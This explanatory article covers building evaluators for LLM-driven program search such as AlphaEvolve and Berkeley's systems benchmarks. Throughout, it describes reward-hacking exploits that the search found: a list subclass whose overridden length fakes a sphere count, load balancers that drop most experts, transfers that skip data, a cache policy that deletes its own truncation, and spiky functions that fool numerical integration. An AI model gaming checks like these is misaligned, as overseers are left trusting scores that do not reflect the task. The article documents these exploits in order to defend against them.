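# Building Trustworthy Evaluators for Automated Program Search: Beyond Unit Tests

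## Program search and the evaluator that steers it

In automated program search, a machine generates many candidate programs, a separate piece of software called the evaluator scores each one, and the search keeps the best-scoring ones. The evaluator includes everything used to produce the score, including tests, timing measurements, and in some systems a language model acting as judge. Engineers use program search where checking an answer takes far less work than finding one, for instance in scheduling jobs on a cluster, speeding up numerical code, or repairing bugs. The search returns the program that the evaluator ranks highest. Whether that program is what anybody wanted depends on how closely the evaluator's measurements match the author's intention.

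### The search loop

Most current systems use a large language model to write the candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed the logs of 600 runs with three such search methods. All three follow the same cycle:

1. Propose: the language model receives the current program and some earlier candidates, and writes an edited version.
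2. Run: the evaluator executes the new candidate on test inputs or in a simulator.
3. Score: the evaluator turns the result into a number, such as the throughput of a schedule.
4. Select: the search keeps the candidates with the best scores.
5. Repeat: the survivors go into the next prompt, and the model edits them again.

Each run went through 200 rounds. With 40 runs for each combination of task and method, the search produced 8,000 programs per combination. That is far more than anyone will read, so for most candidates people see only the score. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, uses the same cycle.

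Plain repeated sampling selects among programs without editing them. The model attempts the task many times from the same prompt, without seeing its earlier attempts, and the evaluator picks one. This approach depends on the evaluator as much as evolutionary search does. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 attempts per problem this way. The gap between sampling and evolution is smaller than published comparisons suggest. In the runs that Oved and colleagues priced, one evolutionary proposal used about six times as much text as one independent sample. When both approaches had the same budget, evolution led by 5% or less on 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. The lead was larger with a different language model, so this result is not general.

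Reinforcement learning on code also selects by score, but it changes the model itself. The model attempts programming tasks, the tests supply the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, note that a model trained on faulty tests may learn to exploit the faults. It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audits environments whose tests acted as the reward but makes no claim about training. Rajan also cites a preregistered experiment in which leaky tests shifted the result on unseen problems by only 0.20 points.

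### Testing a sorting function

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in increasing order. A unit test checks that a piece of code gives the expected result on a chosen input. For example, given [3, 1, 2], the function should return [1, 2, 3]. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right, which here is the answer the programmer wrote down.

A lookup table with one entry, which maps [3, 1, 2] to [1, 2, 3], passes this test without sorting anything. Adding ten more examples does not fix this if the generator can see them, because a longer table would pass those too. The lookup table is a false accept, a candidate that the evaluator passes although it does not do what was wanted.

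The opposite error is a false reject, in which the evaluator fails a correct candidate. For example, when a program sorts people by age, two people aged 42 can come out in either order. A test that accepts only one order fails every correct program that outputs the other. Brown and colleagues found false rejects in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, when they ran its test suites on solutions it lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one such solution failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and some used inputs that broke the problem's rules.

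Property-based testing checks that a rule holds for every input, instead of comparing each output with a written answer. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an attempt to validate that, for every x in an input space X, the property P(x, f(x)) holds, where f is the function under test. Nobody can try every x, so a generator produces random ones and the test checks P on each. QuickCheck, a Haskell library, made the technique popular, and Hypothesis is the best-known version for Python. The technique is still uncommon. Vikram and colleagues found that 222 of some 180,000 Python packages listed Hypothesis as a dependency.

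Vikram and colleagues' introductory example is Python's built-in sorting function. The test generates random lists of integers, sorts them, and checks that no element is larger than the one after it. The lookup table fails as soon as the generator produces an unsorted list that isn't in the table. But a function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no pair of elements out of order. Vikram and colleagues note that the test never checks whether the input and output have the same elements, and that its generator never produces an empty input.

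The fix is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same items, each occurring the same number of times. This rules out the empty list for every non-empty input. It also catches a lookup table that returns a stored answer when given a list it does not contain. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq*, a 2026 paper on machine-checked proofs, defines a sort f as correct if, for every list l, f(l) is sorted and is a permutation of l. The evaluator has to count occurrences because a wrong output can be sorted and have the right length and set of values, as [1, 2, 2] does for the input [1, 1, 2].

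Even with a complete property, a test that samples inputs can miss a fault that appears only on rare ones. The more common trouble, though, seems to be an incomplete property. Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing*, had students at Brown University write oracles for a function that sorts people by age. Of the 202 oracles that worked at a basic level, 50 had at least one hole:

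| Flaw in the oracle | Number of oracles |
|---|---|
| Accepted outputs with the wrong people in them | 34 |
| Accepted outputs of the wrong length | 16 |
| Accepted outputs in the wrong order | 4 |
| Rejected some valid outputs | 1 |

Some oracles had more than one flaw. Nearly all the people who wrote the oracles were in their first semester, so the rates are weak evidence about professionals, but the pattern is still instructive. Almost everyone checked the order, which the word "sort" brings to mind, but far more people forgot the condition that seemed too obvious to mention.

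In ordinary programming that omission might do no harm, since few programmers would submit a sorting function that always returns an empty list, but in a search it can decide the outcome. If the evaluator checks only order and then ranks the passing candidates by speed, hardly any correct sort can be faster than a function that immediately returns an empty list. This is an evaluator exploit, a way to score well without doing the task, which much of the literature calls reward hacking. The permutation check has to be a gate, a condition that a candidate must meet before its speed counts.

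### How selection magnifies evaluator errors

In a hypothetical search, 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and the tests pass all of them along with 5% of the 900 wrong ones. That leaves 145 passing programs, 45 of them wrong. A program picked at random from these has about a 31% chance of being wrong, even though the tests reject 95% of wrong candidates.

More candidates do not help beyond a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let p be the share of correct candidates, τ the chance that the tests pass a correct one and f the chance that they pass a wrong one. Then a = τp is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the search picks at random among the accepted candidates, the chance of ending up with a correct program after N attempts is

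(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor, the chance that anything passes, climbs towards 1, while the first factor, a/s, stays fixed. With the numbers above, success rises from 10% with one candidate to about 55% with ten and 69% with a hundred, where it levels off.

The ceiling depends heavily on the other quantities. If only 1% of candidates are correct, as on a hard task, it drops to 17%. If the tests pass 0.5% of wrong candidates instead of 5%, it rises from 69% to 96%. False rejects also lower it, from 69% to 53% if the tests fail half of the correct programs. When f is zero, as with a proof checker, false rejects don't lower the ceiling because everything that passes is correct. The search just requires more attempts.

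Stroebl and colleagues found this ceiling in real data. They selected programs with the original unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and then checked the selected programs against a much larger hidden suite. The false accepts included a function that turned decimals into integers, a case the original tests didn't cover, and one that failed on an empty list. Weaker models produced more false accepts, and some produced so many that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. When the researchers set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Models solve the easy exercises within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard ones, where correct programs are rare and false accepts make up a larger share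 of the passes.

Iyengar's formula assumes that candidates are independent of one another once the task is fixed. Iyengar's measurements give little reason to assume the same of evaluators. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Two test suites that each pass 5% of wrong programs may therefore jointly pass more than the 0.25% expected if they were independent.

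Picking the top score is riskier than picking at random among passes, because the result no longer depends on the average quality of the accepted candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 independent candidates has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit that outscores every legitimate solution. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and if one appears it wins. With 5,000 candidates the chance is above 99%. A person who read twenty candidates at random would have only about a 2% chance of seeing an exploit, so finding none is weak evidence that the winner is legitimate. Iyengar's general result is that, as the number of candidates N grows, the chance of success approaches the share of programs at the very top of the score range that are correct, which in this example is zero.

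Candidates in an evolutionary search are not independent, since each descends from earlier winners. An exploit may therefore turn up in fewer runs than the calculation implies, but when it does, later candidates inherit it. Oved and colleagues observed this on a task that involved scheduling 300 database transactions. The top program scored five times as high as the best that independent sampling had found, but it had scheduled only 3 of them. Only three of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a winner. In the worst of those runs, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit. When the researchers credited only schedules that included every transaction, the fivefold lead shrank to 2%. The same audit found no such winners on two geometry tasks where the evaluator validated each output itself.

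False accepts are also harder to notice because they look like success, whereas a failure prompts somebody to ask why. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 evaluator defects that its authors found while building and auditing a suite of coding tasks. Twenty-four were false rejects and two were false accepts, and in all but one case the authors had first blamed the model. The imbalance may reflect the suite or which errors people look for.

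### Qualities that a test can and cannot observe

So far, "correct" has meant producing the right output. The usual reference for software's other qualities is the product quality model in the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2023), has nine characteristics. It added safety to the earlier list and replaced usability with "interaction capability" and portability with "flexibility". The meanings of the nine suggest a division by how easily a test can measure them, though the standard does not rank them this way.

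| Characteristic | What running the program can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Right outputs on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and needs that nobody wrote down |
| Performance efficiency | Time, memory and throughput on one workload | Other workloads and machines |
| Compatibility | Data exchange with the systems in the test | Systems absent from the test |
| Reliability | Crashes during the run | Months of operation |
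| Security | Resistance to the attacks tried | Attackers who try something else |
| Interaction capability | Whether the controls respond | Whether people can learn and operate them |
| Maintainability | Very little | How hard the next change will be |
| Flexibility | Behaviour in the environments tried | Future requirements and environments |
| Safety | Response to simulated hazards | Hazards in the real setting |

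Running a program in a test measures its output and speed more directly than its other qualities, but only for the inputs and machines tested. Security depends on what attacks an adversary will devise, and maintainability on changes that nobody has requested yet. Interaction capability depends on people, and for a related reason ISO/IEC separate it from usability. They treat interaction capability as a property of the product, and usability as whether particular users in a particular setting complete their tasks effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. A product needs interaction capability to be usable, but that alone does not guarantee usability.

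Research on the quality of generated code has mostly focused on what existing tools can measure. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers on qualities other than correctness. Security received 33.6% of the attention, performance efficiency 23.3%, maintainability 17.2% and reliability 5.2%. They attribute part of this imbalance to convenience, since ready-made tools can scan or time code in isolation, whereas usability, compatibility and reliability depend on the surrounding system or its users. Researchers often measure even the well-studied qualities by proxy, for example by counting warnings from a code scanner. Sun and colleagues also held two workshops with 15 practitioners from seven organisations, including three of the paper's own authors. The participants worried most about the maintainability of generated code, especially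 in large codebases with components 10 to 15 years old.

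## AlphaEvolve: how the scoring function shapes the search

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. The mathematicians frequently watched a short early run, changed the setup and started again, often because the search had found a way to exploit the evaluator.

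### What the user supplies and what the system may edit

An AlphaEvolve experiment needs three things from its user:

- **Problem statement:** a description of the goal in ordinary language, which becomes part of the prompt.
- **Starting program:** a complete but usually naive solution, which the language models then edit.
- **Evaluation function:** code that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

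Two comment markers in the starting program enclose the code that the models may rewrite. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code outside the markers stays fixed and connects the edited parts to the evaluation function, and that the search always tries to maximise the scores. To minimise a quantity, the evaluation function returns its negative. In the version Google Cloud offers customers, the prompt shows only the editable block by default. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a setting adds the surrounding fixed code, which helps with complex programs. If that code includes the checks, the prompt also shows what the checks leave out.

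AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero, counting modulo 3. A fixed program started with an empty set and repeatedly added the highest-priority vector that did not break this rule. The search rewrote only the function that assigned the priorities. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before. Because the fixed program enforced the rule, even a poor priority function would produce a valid cap set, though a small one.

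FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can optimise several scores at once. Being able to edit more code probably also creates more ways to exploit the evaluator, since the candidate program now produces most of what the evaluator has to check.

### Turning the kissing problem into a score

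The kissing problem is to find the largest number of spheres of radius 1 that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, which is how many coins fit around another coin of the same size. In 11 dimensions the answer is unknown. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, improving on the previous best of 592, and the best proven upper limit is 868.

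The objective is the number of spheres, but that number makes a poor score. Nearly every small change to an arrangement of 592 spheres either leaves the count at 592 or makes two spheres overlap. The search would have no way to tell which of the failed attempts at 593 came closest. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, therefore fixed the number of spheres in advance and scored the overlap:

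1. The candidate returns a fixed number of directions, say 593.
2. The evaluator places a sphere in each direction with its centre at distance 2 from the origin, so that every sphere touches the central one.
3. For each pair of spheres, the evaluator measures the distance d between the centres. If d is less than 2, the spheres overlap, and the pair receives a penalty of 2 − d.
4. The evaluator adds up the penalties. A total of zero means that the arrangement is valid.

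The total penalty, summed over all pairs, is L = Σ max(0, 2 − d), and the goal of the search is to reduce L to zero.

Suppose the task is to fit seven circles around a central one in the plane, which is impossible. If six sit in their perfect positions and the seventh lies exactly on top of one of them, the penalty is 2. Moving the seventh into the middle of a gap lowers the penalty to about 1.93, and spreading all seven evenly lowers it to about 1.85. A pass-or-fail score would be the same for all three arrangements, whereas the penalty falls as the arrangement improves. Because the penalty never reaches zero, none of them counts as a solution.

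Computers store most real numbers only approximately, so the computed penalty for a valid arrangement may be slightly above zero. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a total penalty below roughly 10⁻²⁰, then proved that an exact arrangement exists close to the approximate one. The search used the score to find the arrangement, but the proof that 593 spheres fit does not depend on rounding.

For most problems of this kind, each candidate is a search algorithm rather than an arrangement. The algorithm receives the best arrangement so far and has a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve it. The evaluator then scores the best arrangement the algorithm finds. This makes good use of expensive language models, because one program can examine millions of arrangements. But each of those arrangements is also a chance to hit a flaw in the evaluator, so the errors that selection magnifies matter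 even more.

A valid score may still measure something other than what people value. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) doubts that the 593rd sphere matters much to mathematicians, and finds the two papers that reached 592 more interesting because of the methods they developed. Davis is a computer scientist and says he is not an expert on the problem. He has a more specific objection to another celebrated result, AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Some of these multiply complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones. Davis calculates that the method therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for matrices of real numbers. The score counted multiplications correctly, but that count doesn't measure how much computation the algorithm requires.

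Davis also asked how much human work went into the successful runs and which problems had yielded nothing new. Georgiev and colleagues later reported results for all 67 problems they tried, including failures, and said preparation usually took no more than a few hours. Other users needed longer. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes about eleven experiments on a single problem. The most time-consuming part was revising the tests, penalties and stopping rules until they matched the mathematical goal.

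### Smooth scores

A pass-or-fail score gives nearly all early candidates the same value, so selection among them is close to random. A smooth score changes a little when the candidate changes a little, so the search can keep small improvements and build on them (hill-climbing). On a problem about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the touching cylinders. They report no measurements of the gain, and they claim it only for some problems.

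A smooth score needs carefully chosen weights. One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional versions of planes) as possible. The search had stalled because it had no signal for whether a new idea was close. The mathematician considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but worried that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

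How large the penalty must be depends on how many hyperplanes a solution can save by missing edges. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is minus the number of hyperplanes, minus a penalty for each missed edge. A complete solution with six hyperplanes scores −6. With a penalty of 0.1 per edge, a solution with five hyperplanes that misses one edge scores −5.1 and ranks higher. The penalty must exceed 1 to reverse that order. Even then, a solution with four hyperplanes that missed only one edge would outrank the complete one if the penalty were below 2. The safest approach is to use the penalty to guide the search, but to accept a solution as a result only if it misses no edges.

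The same defect may call for a penalty in one problem and rejection in another. In Google's introductory AlphaEvolve tutorial, users pack 26 circles of any size into a square, and the score is the sum of the radii. The evaluator returns minus infinity if circles overlap or leave the square. Rejection works here because valid packings are easy to produce and the sum of the radii already changes smoothly. In the kissing problem, rejecting every overlap would leave the search with no candidates to improve, because nobody had a valid arrangement of 593 spheres.

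### The evaluation harness

Ordinary software needs more checks than a geometric construction. Google Cloud's 2026 guidance for AlphaEvolve calls the program that runs them an evaluation harness. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* arranges the checks in three stages:

1. **Validation.** The harness looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the candidate's main logic. If it finds any, it skips the remaining stages and returns a huge negative score, such as −10¹².
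2. **Verification.** The harness runs the candidate in an isolated environment on unit tests and other functional tests. It reports how many the candidate passes.
3. **Evaluation.** For candidates that work correctly, the harness measures what the user wants to improve, such as running time or memory use.

The harness then returns an overall score, the separate measurements, and a text description of any failures. Later prompts can include that description so the language model avoids repeating a mistake.

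Early rejection saves computing time and keeps some dangerous code from running. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* also recommends checking whether a working program is allowed to run, for instance under a company's security and compliance rules. AlphaEvolve does not build on candidates that fail at this stage. Inspecting code before it runs cannot reveal everything the code will do, so the second stage needs isolation as well.

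The third stage can be slow. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* suggests keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. For measurements that take longer, it recommends an evaluation cascade, in which every candidate takes a quick test and only the promising ones go on to the full evaluation. The quick test must agree reasonably well with the full evaluation, or the cascade will discard the best candidates before measuring them properly.

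Google Cloud also tells users to compute the score deterministically. Otherwise a mediocre candidate can win through a lucky measurement. Running times vary even on the same machine, so the guidance recommends warm-up runs and taking the best of several measurements. Simulations should use fixed random seeds. Fixing the seeds or workloads makes candidates comparable, but the search can also adapt to them, a problem that recurs with scheduling algorithms.

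Google Cloud proposes conjoint analysis for scoring qualities that people can judge but not define. An expert compares pairs of outputs and picks the better one in each. A statistical model, logistic regression, then learns a formula that predicts these choices, and the harness uses the formula as the score. Google Cloud warns against using a language model's ratings directly, because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. Novikov and colleagues were more permissive, describing language-model grades as an optional score for properties such as simplicity. A formula learned from an expert's choices avoids the noise, but if the search invents outputs that look very different from the pairs the expert saw, the formula may consistently rank them badly.

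### What partial credit can wrongly reward

Google Cloud's guidance recommends partial credit for partly correct programs. It would score a program that passes four of five tests at 0.8, reasoning that the program is closer to correct than one that passes none. That is often true, but the number of tests passed does not measure how far a program is from a correct one.

The sorting function from earlier could be tested on five inputs: an empty list, [5], [2, 2], [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2]. A function that returns its input unchanged passes the first four and scores 0.8, although it does no sorting. A proper sorting algorithm with a small bug that drops the last item passes only the empty list and scores 0.2. The second program needs only one small edit to work, while the first needs a whole algorithm, but the search would be more likely to build on the first because of its higher score.

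More varied tests reduce this problem. If 95 of 100 tests use shuffled lists, the function that returns its input scores badly. The evaluator can also score properties separately, so that the program with the small bug gets credit for putting the remaining items in order. But every extra score gives the search something else to optimise. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would get full marks for order.

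Google Cloud's pages seem to disagree about how strictly to treat correctness. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard requirements, because they guide the search better than pass or fail. *Quantify the optimization target* calls for correctness to be a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failing score however fast it is, and calls this the main defence against exploits. The two fit together if partial credit only ranks incorrect candidates against one another. For instance, let q be the share of tests passed and v the speed-up over the starting program. The evaluator could return:

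- q − 1, if q is less than 1
- v, if q equals 1

All incorrect candidates then score below zero, and all passing ones score above it. A program that passes 80% of the tests scores −0.2 and ranks above one that passes 20%, which scores −0.8. However fast they run, both rank below any program that passes every test.

### Weighted sums, gates and Pareto fronts

Most users care about several qualities, and the way the evaluator combines them can decide which program wins. Consider three invented candidates:

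| Candidate | Tests passed | Speed-up | Security check | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2× | Fail | 0.70 |
| B | 100% | 1.5× | Pass | 0.85 |
| C | 95% | 3× | Pass | 0.975 |

The last column uses the formula

score = 0.5 × tests + 0.3 × speed-up/3 + 0.2 × security,

where security counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Candidate C wins, although it fails one test in twenty. It loses only 0.025 for those failures and gains 0.15 over B for its speed.

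Different weights could reverse the order. B and C both pass the security check, so only tests and speed separate them. B wins if the weight on tests is more than ten times the weight on speed. With weights of 0.75 for tests, 0.05 for speed and 0.2 for security, B scores 0.975 and C scores 0.9625. But a new candidate that matched C on tests and security and ran six times as fast as the starting program would score 1.0125 and beat B. A weighted sum always lets extra speed make up for lost correctness, so a long search can find a candidate fast enough to outscore a more correct one.

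With gates, speed can't make up for a failure. If a candidate must pass every test and the security check before its speed counts, only B remains. This is the right choice if each failed test shows a real fault. If C failed because some tests reject valid outputs, the gate discards the best program of the three. Users therefore need to examine the tests in a gate more carefully than tests that only contribute a few points. A gate also gives the search no guidance while every candidate is failing, so it is useful to give partial credit to candidates that haven't passed.

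A Pareto front makes it unnecessary to choose between the qualities. A candidate is on the front unless another is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. All three candidates in the example are on the front. C is the fastest. A and B both pass more tests than C, while A is faster than B and B is more secure than A.

This helps the search because the models may be able to combine A's faster method with B's safer code. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores often improved results even when they cared about only one. They suggest that programs which do well on different scores differ in structure, and so give the models more varied ideas. When an evaluator returns several scores, Google Cloud's version of AlphaEvolve keeps the best program for each and can also base new programs on ones from the Pareto front.

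A front does not determine which program to use, though, and it loses its value if there are too many scores, because a program that does badly overall can stay on it by doing well on one of them. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores. If 1,000 candidates had random, independent scores, about 7 would be on the front with two scores, about 157 with five and about 765 with ten. Real scores are rarely independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. For the three candidates here, it would be sensible to let A and C contribute ideas to the search but accept only programs that pass both gates, such as B, as the final result.

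Averaging scores over different inputs involves a similar trade-off. Georgiev and colleagues looked for a general method of placing n thin triangles so that together they cover as little area as possible. They scored each method by its average over small and large values of n. One evolved program did well on average but became noticeably worse when n was just above a power of two. The researchers found these jumps, which the average alone would not have shown, by plotting the results for each n, and then prompted the system to correct them.

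### Exploits that users met

Keeping the evaluation function out of the editable block stops the models from rewriting it, but not from misleading it. One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study found that a candidate had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The following Python code illustrates the trick:

```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
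        return 600
```

A `Points` object might contain three points while Python's `len` function returns 600 for it. An evaluator that uses `len` to count spheres would then record 600, even though its own code is unchanged. Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how the mathematician fixed this. One reliable fix is to run the candidate in a separate process and have it write its answer as plain numbers. The evaluator then reads the numbers into its own list and counts them, so it never uses the candidate's definitions.

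Bérczi's exploit relied on information exposed by the evaluator. He was studying singularities, points where the shape defined by an equation crosses itself or has a sharp corner. Mathematicians try to remove singularities through a sequence of changes called blow-ups. To prove that the sequence ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each singularity a value that keeps falling until the process stops. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to search for such a function in a simplified simulation, allowing temporary delays before the value fell.

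In the first few runs, the ranking functions exploited signals in the simulation that changed with time. One was the number of exceptional divisors, the new pieces of the shape that blow-ups create. A function that returned the negative of this number would fall each time a new piece appeared, whatever happened to the singularity, so it would not help explain why the process ends.

Bérczi closed the loophole by giving the function only a fixed list of measurements of the current singularity, without the history of the run or any source of randomness. He also required identical inputs to produce identical outputs. Without this requirement, a function could track the run's progress by counting how often the simulator had called it. The requirement would not have been enough alone, since a function that reads the number of divisors from its input would also meet it.

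In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function f that made a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible. It could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical estimate and received an impossibly high score.

Suppose, for example, that an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 evenly spaced points. If the curve is zero at all those points but has tall spikes between them, the estimated area is zero. If the evaluator divides by that estimate, the score becomes enormous. Using more points doesn't fix the problem, because the search can still find curves with narrower spikes that fit between them.

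The researchers did not repair this evaluator. They write that they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. Such a function cannot have spikes that the evaluator misses between sample points, and the evaluator can calculate the integrals exactly as finite sums. With this restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several related problems. The restriction might exclude the best function, but step functions with narrower steps can approximate many other functions closely.

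Earlier work had proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be an error. This check, which most software tasks lack, would have missed an exploit that scored 0.39. Because the best known function reached 0.37, that score would have looked like a discovery.

Two related weaknesses appear elsewhere in the same work. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked only a finite set of points, and the search found functions that exploited this. In other problems, the result depended on where a function last changes sign, and ordinary computer arithmetic can miss a shallow dip below zero because it rounds numbers. The researchers wrote a fast evaluator, which they describe as leaky, using ordinary arithmetic, and a slower one using exact fractions. For bounds on how densely spheres can fill space, they needed higher precision and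 exact fractions to define the evaluator at all.

A fast evaluator can still guide the search if an exact one checks the best candidates both during the search and at the end. Otherwise most later candidates can descend from an early exploit, leaving none that pass the final exact check. In their work on matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding every number in a candidate's answer to the nearest integer or half-integer, then testing the rounded method exactly. A method therefore gained nothing by working only approximately.

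### What the critique agent caught and missed

The AlphaEvolve team had seen many exploits before the mathematicians joined the study, and put the common patterns into a prompt for a language model they call the critique agent. The agent reads the experiment's setup before the search begins and warns the user about likely loopholes. The user can also run the starting program and evaluation function in a test environment, look at the scores and pictures, and make corrections before starting a search that may last several days.

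Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent was effective at finding common loopholes before a run, but new ones still often appeared during the search. One mathematician said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". A check based on known patterns is likely to miss some loopholes, because the agent reviews the evaluator before the candidates exist and the search can then spend days trying unusual programs against it.

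The study does not establish how much the agent helps. It does not count the loopholes the agent found or missed, or compare the agent's users with people who worked without it. The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, acknowledge that evidence that their tools are effective is limited. The participants also had direct access to the development team and no strict limits on computing costs, so they could restart a suspicious experiment more easily than most users could.

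During a run, the mathematicians relied mainly on charts of the score and pictures of the constructions. Very small increases in the score could mean the search was accumulating gains from rounding errors. A picture could show a strange construction without anyone reading a program of more than a thousand lines. These checks depend on a person knowing what a plausible answer looks like, which is easier for an arrangement of points than for most business software.

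They also reveal little about a program that satisfies the evaluator but fails on cases outside the test set. Bérczi's search produced a ranking function with no violations on 71 test singularities. He then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on that function, added it and other difficult cases to make a set of 100, and ran the search again. The new function had no violations on all 100. Since the search had used every one of these cases, the perfect score was not an independent check, and Bérczi presents the general claims as conjectures.

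## Evolved scheduling and placement algorithms: high scores and hidden regressions

Large computer systems decide which job runs next, which machine runs it and where its data goes. Engineers usually write short rules for these decisions and test them in a simulator that replays a workload, such as a recorded sequence of requests. Program search can use the same simulators as evaluators. A simulator scores each candidate with little compute, but only on the workloads it replays, and it may not check requirements that no human engineer would think of breaking.

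### Ten systems problems at Berkeley

*Let the Barbarians In*, a 2025 paper by Cheng, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley, compared three open-source program search systems on ten problems from computer systems research. The systems were OpenEvolve (which reimplements much of AlphaEvolve), GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. Each ran three times per problem with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 3 Pro. A run had 100 rounds, and most runs took a few hours and cost less than $30.

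The table shows some of the best results, compared with algorithms designed by people:

| Task | Best reported result |
|---|---|
| Balancing load across GPUs | 13 times faster, with similar balance |
| Placing language models on GPUs | Score about 20% higher |
| Scheduling jobs on discounted cloud machines | About 6% cheaper on average |
| Ordering a known batch of database transactions | 60% better |
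| Controlling network congestion | Queues 49% shorter, with similar throughput |
| Sending data between clouds | No improvement |

These results are the best of several attempts, and typical runs did worse. On the discounted-machine task, four of the six combinations of search system and language model produced schedules that cost more on average than the published algorithm's. On the transaction task, the search could examine the whole batch in advance, whereas the algorithm it beat was designed for transactions whose operations are not yet known. Under that harder condition, the search only matched the published algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues suspect the language model had seen in training.

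### Missing experts and missing data

The load-balancing task concerns mixture-of-experts models, which are language models that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Heavily used experts can overload the GPUs that hold them, so a load balancer copies those experts and assigns each copy to a GPU. The evaluator measures balance as the average load per GPU divided by the highest load, so a perfect balance is 1. If three GPUs have loads of 90, 50 and 40, the balance is 60/90, or about 0.67.

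One candidate achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. This presumably left very little load to balance, but a model without most of its experts would be useless. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

On the data-transfer task, the program had to send data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. Some candidates left out parts of the data, which cut the cost by 90%. An evaluator can rule this out by checking that every destination receives every part.

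Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar exploit in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. They searched for a policy that would discard part of this cache with little loss of accuracy. Candidates ranked the entries and kept the best k. One edit deleted the code that cut the list to k entries, so the candidate kept everything. It scored well because discarding nothing loses no accuracy.

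Poudel and colleagues then required each policy to return exactly the permitted number of entries, with no duplicates and no positions outside the cache. The evaluator rejects any other output before measuring accuracy. Policies that keep whole chunks of text follow a looser rule, because their totals rarely match the limit exactly. If the search can change how many chunks a policy keeps, the evaluator also needs an upper limit, such as the permitted number rounded up to a whole chunk.

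These checks are invariants, conditions that every valid output must meet, and they serve as gates, like the permutation check for a sorting function. The researchers added the rules for experts and cache entries only after the search had exploited their absence.

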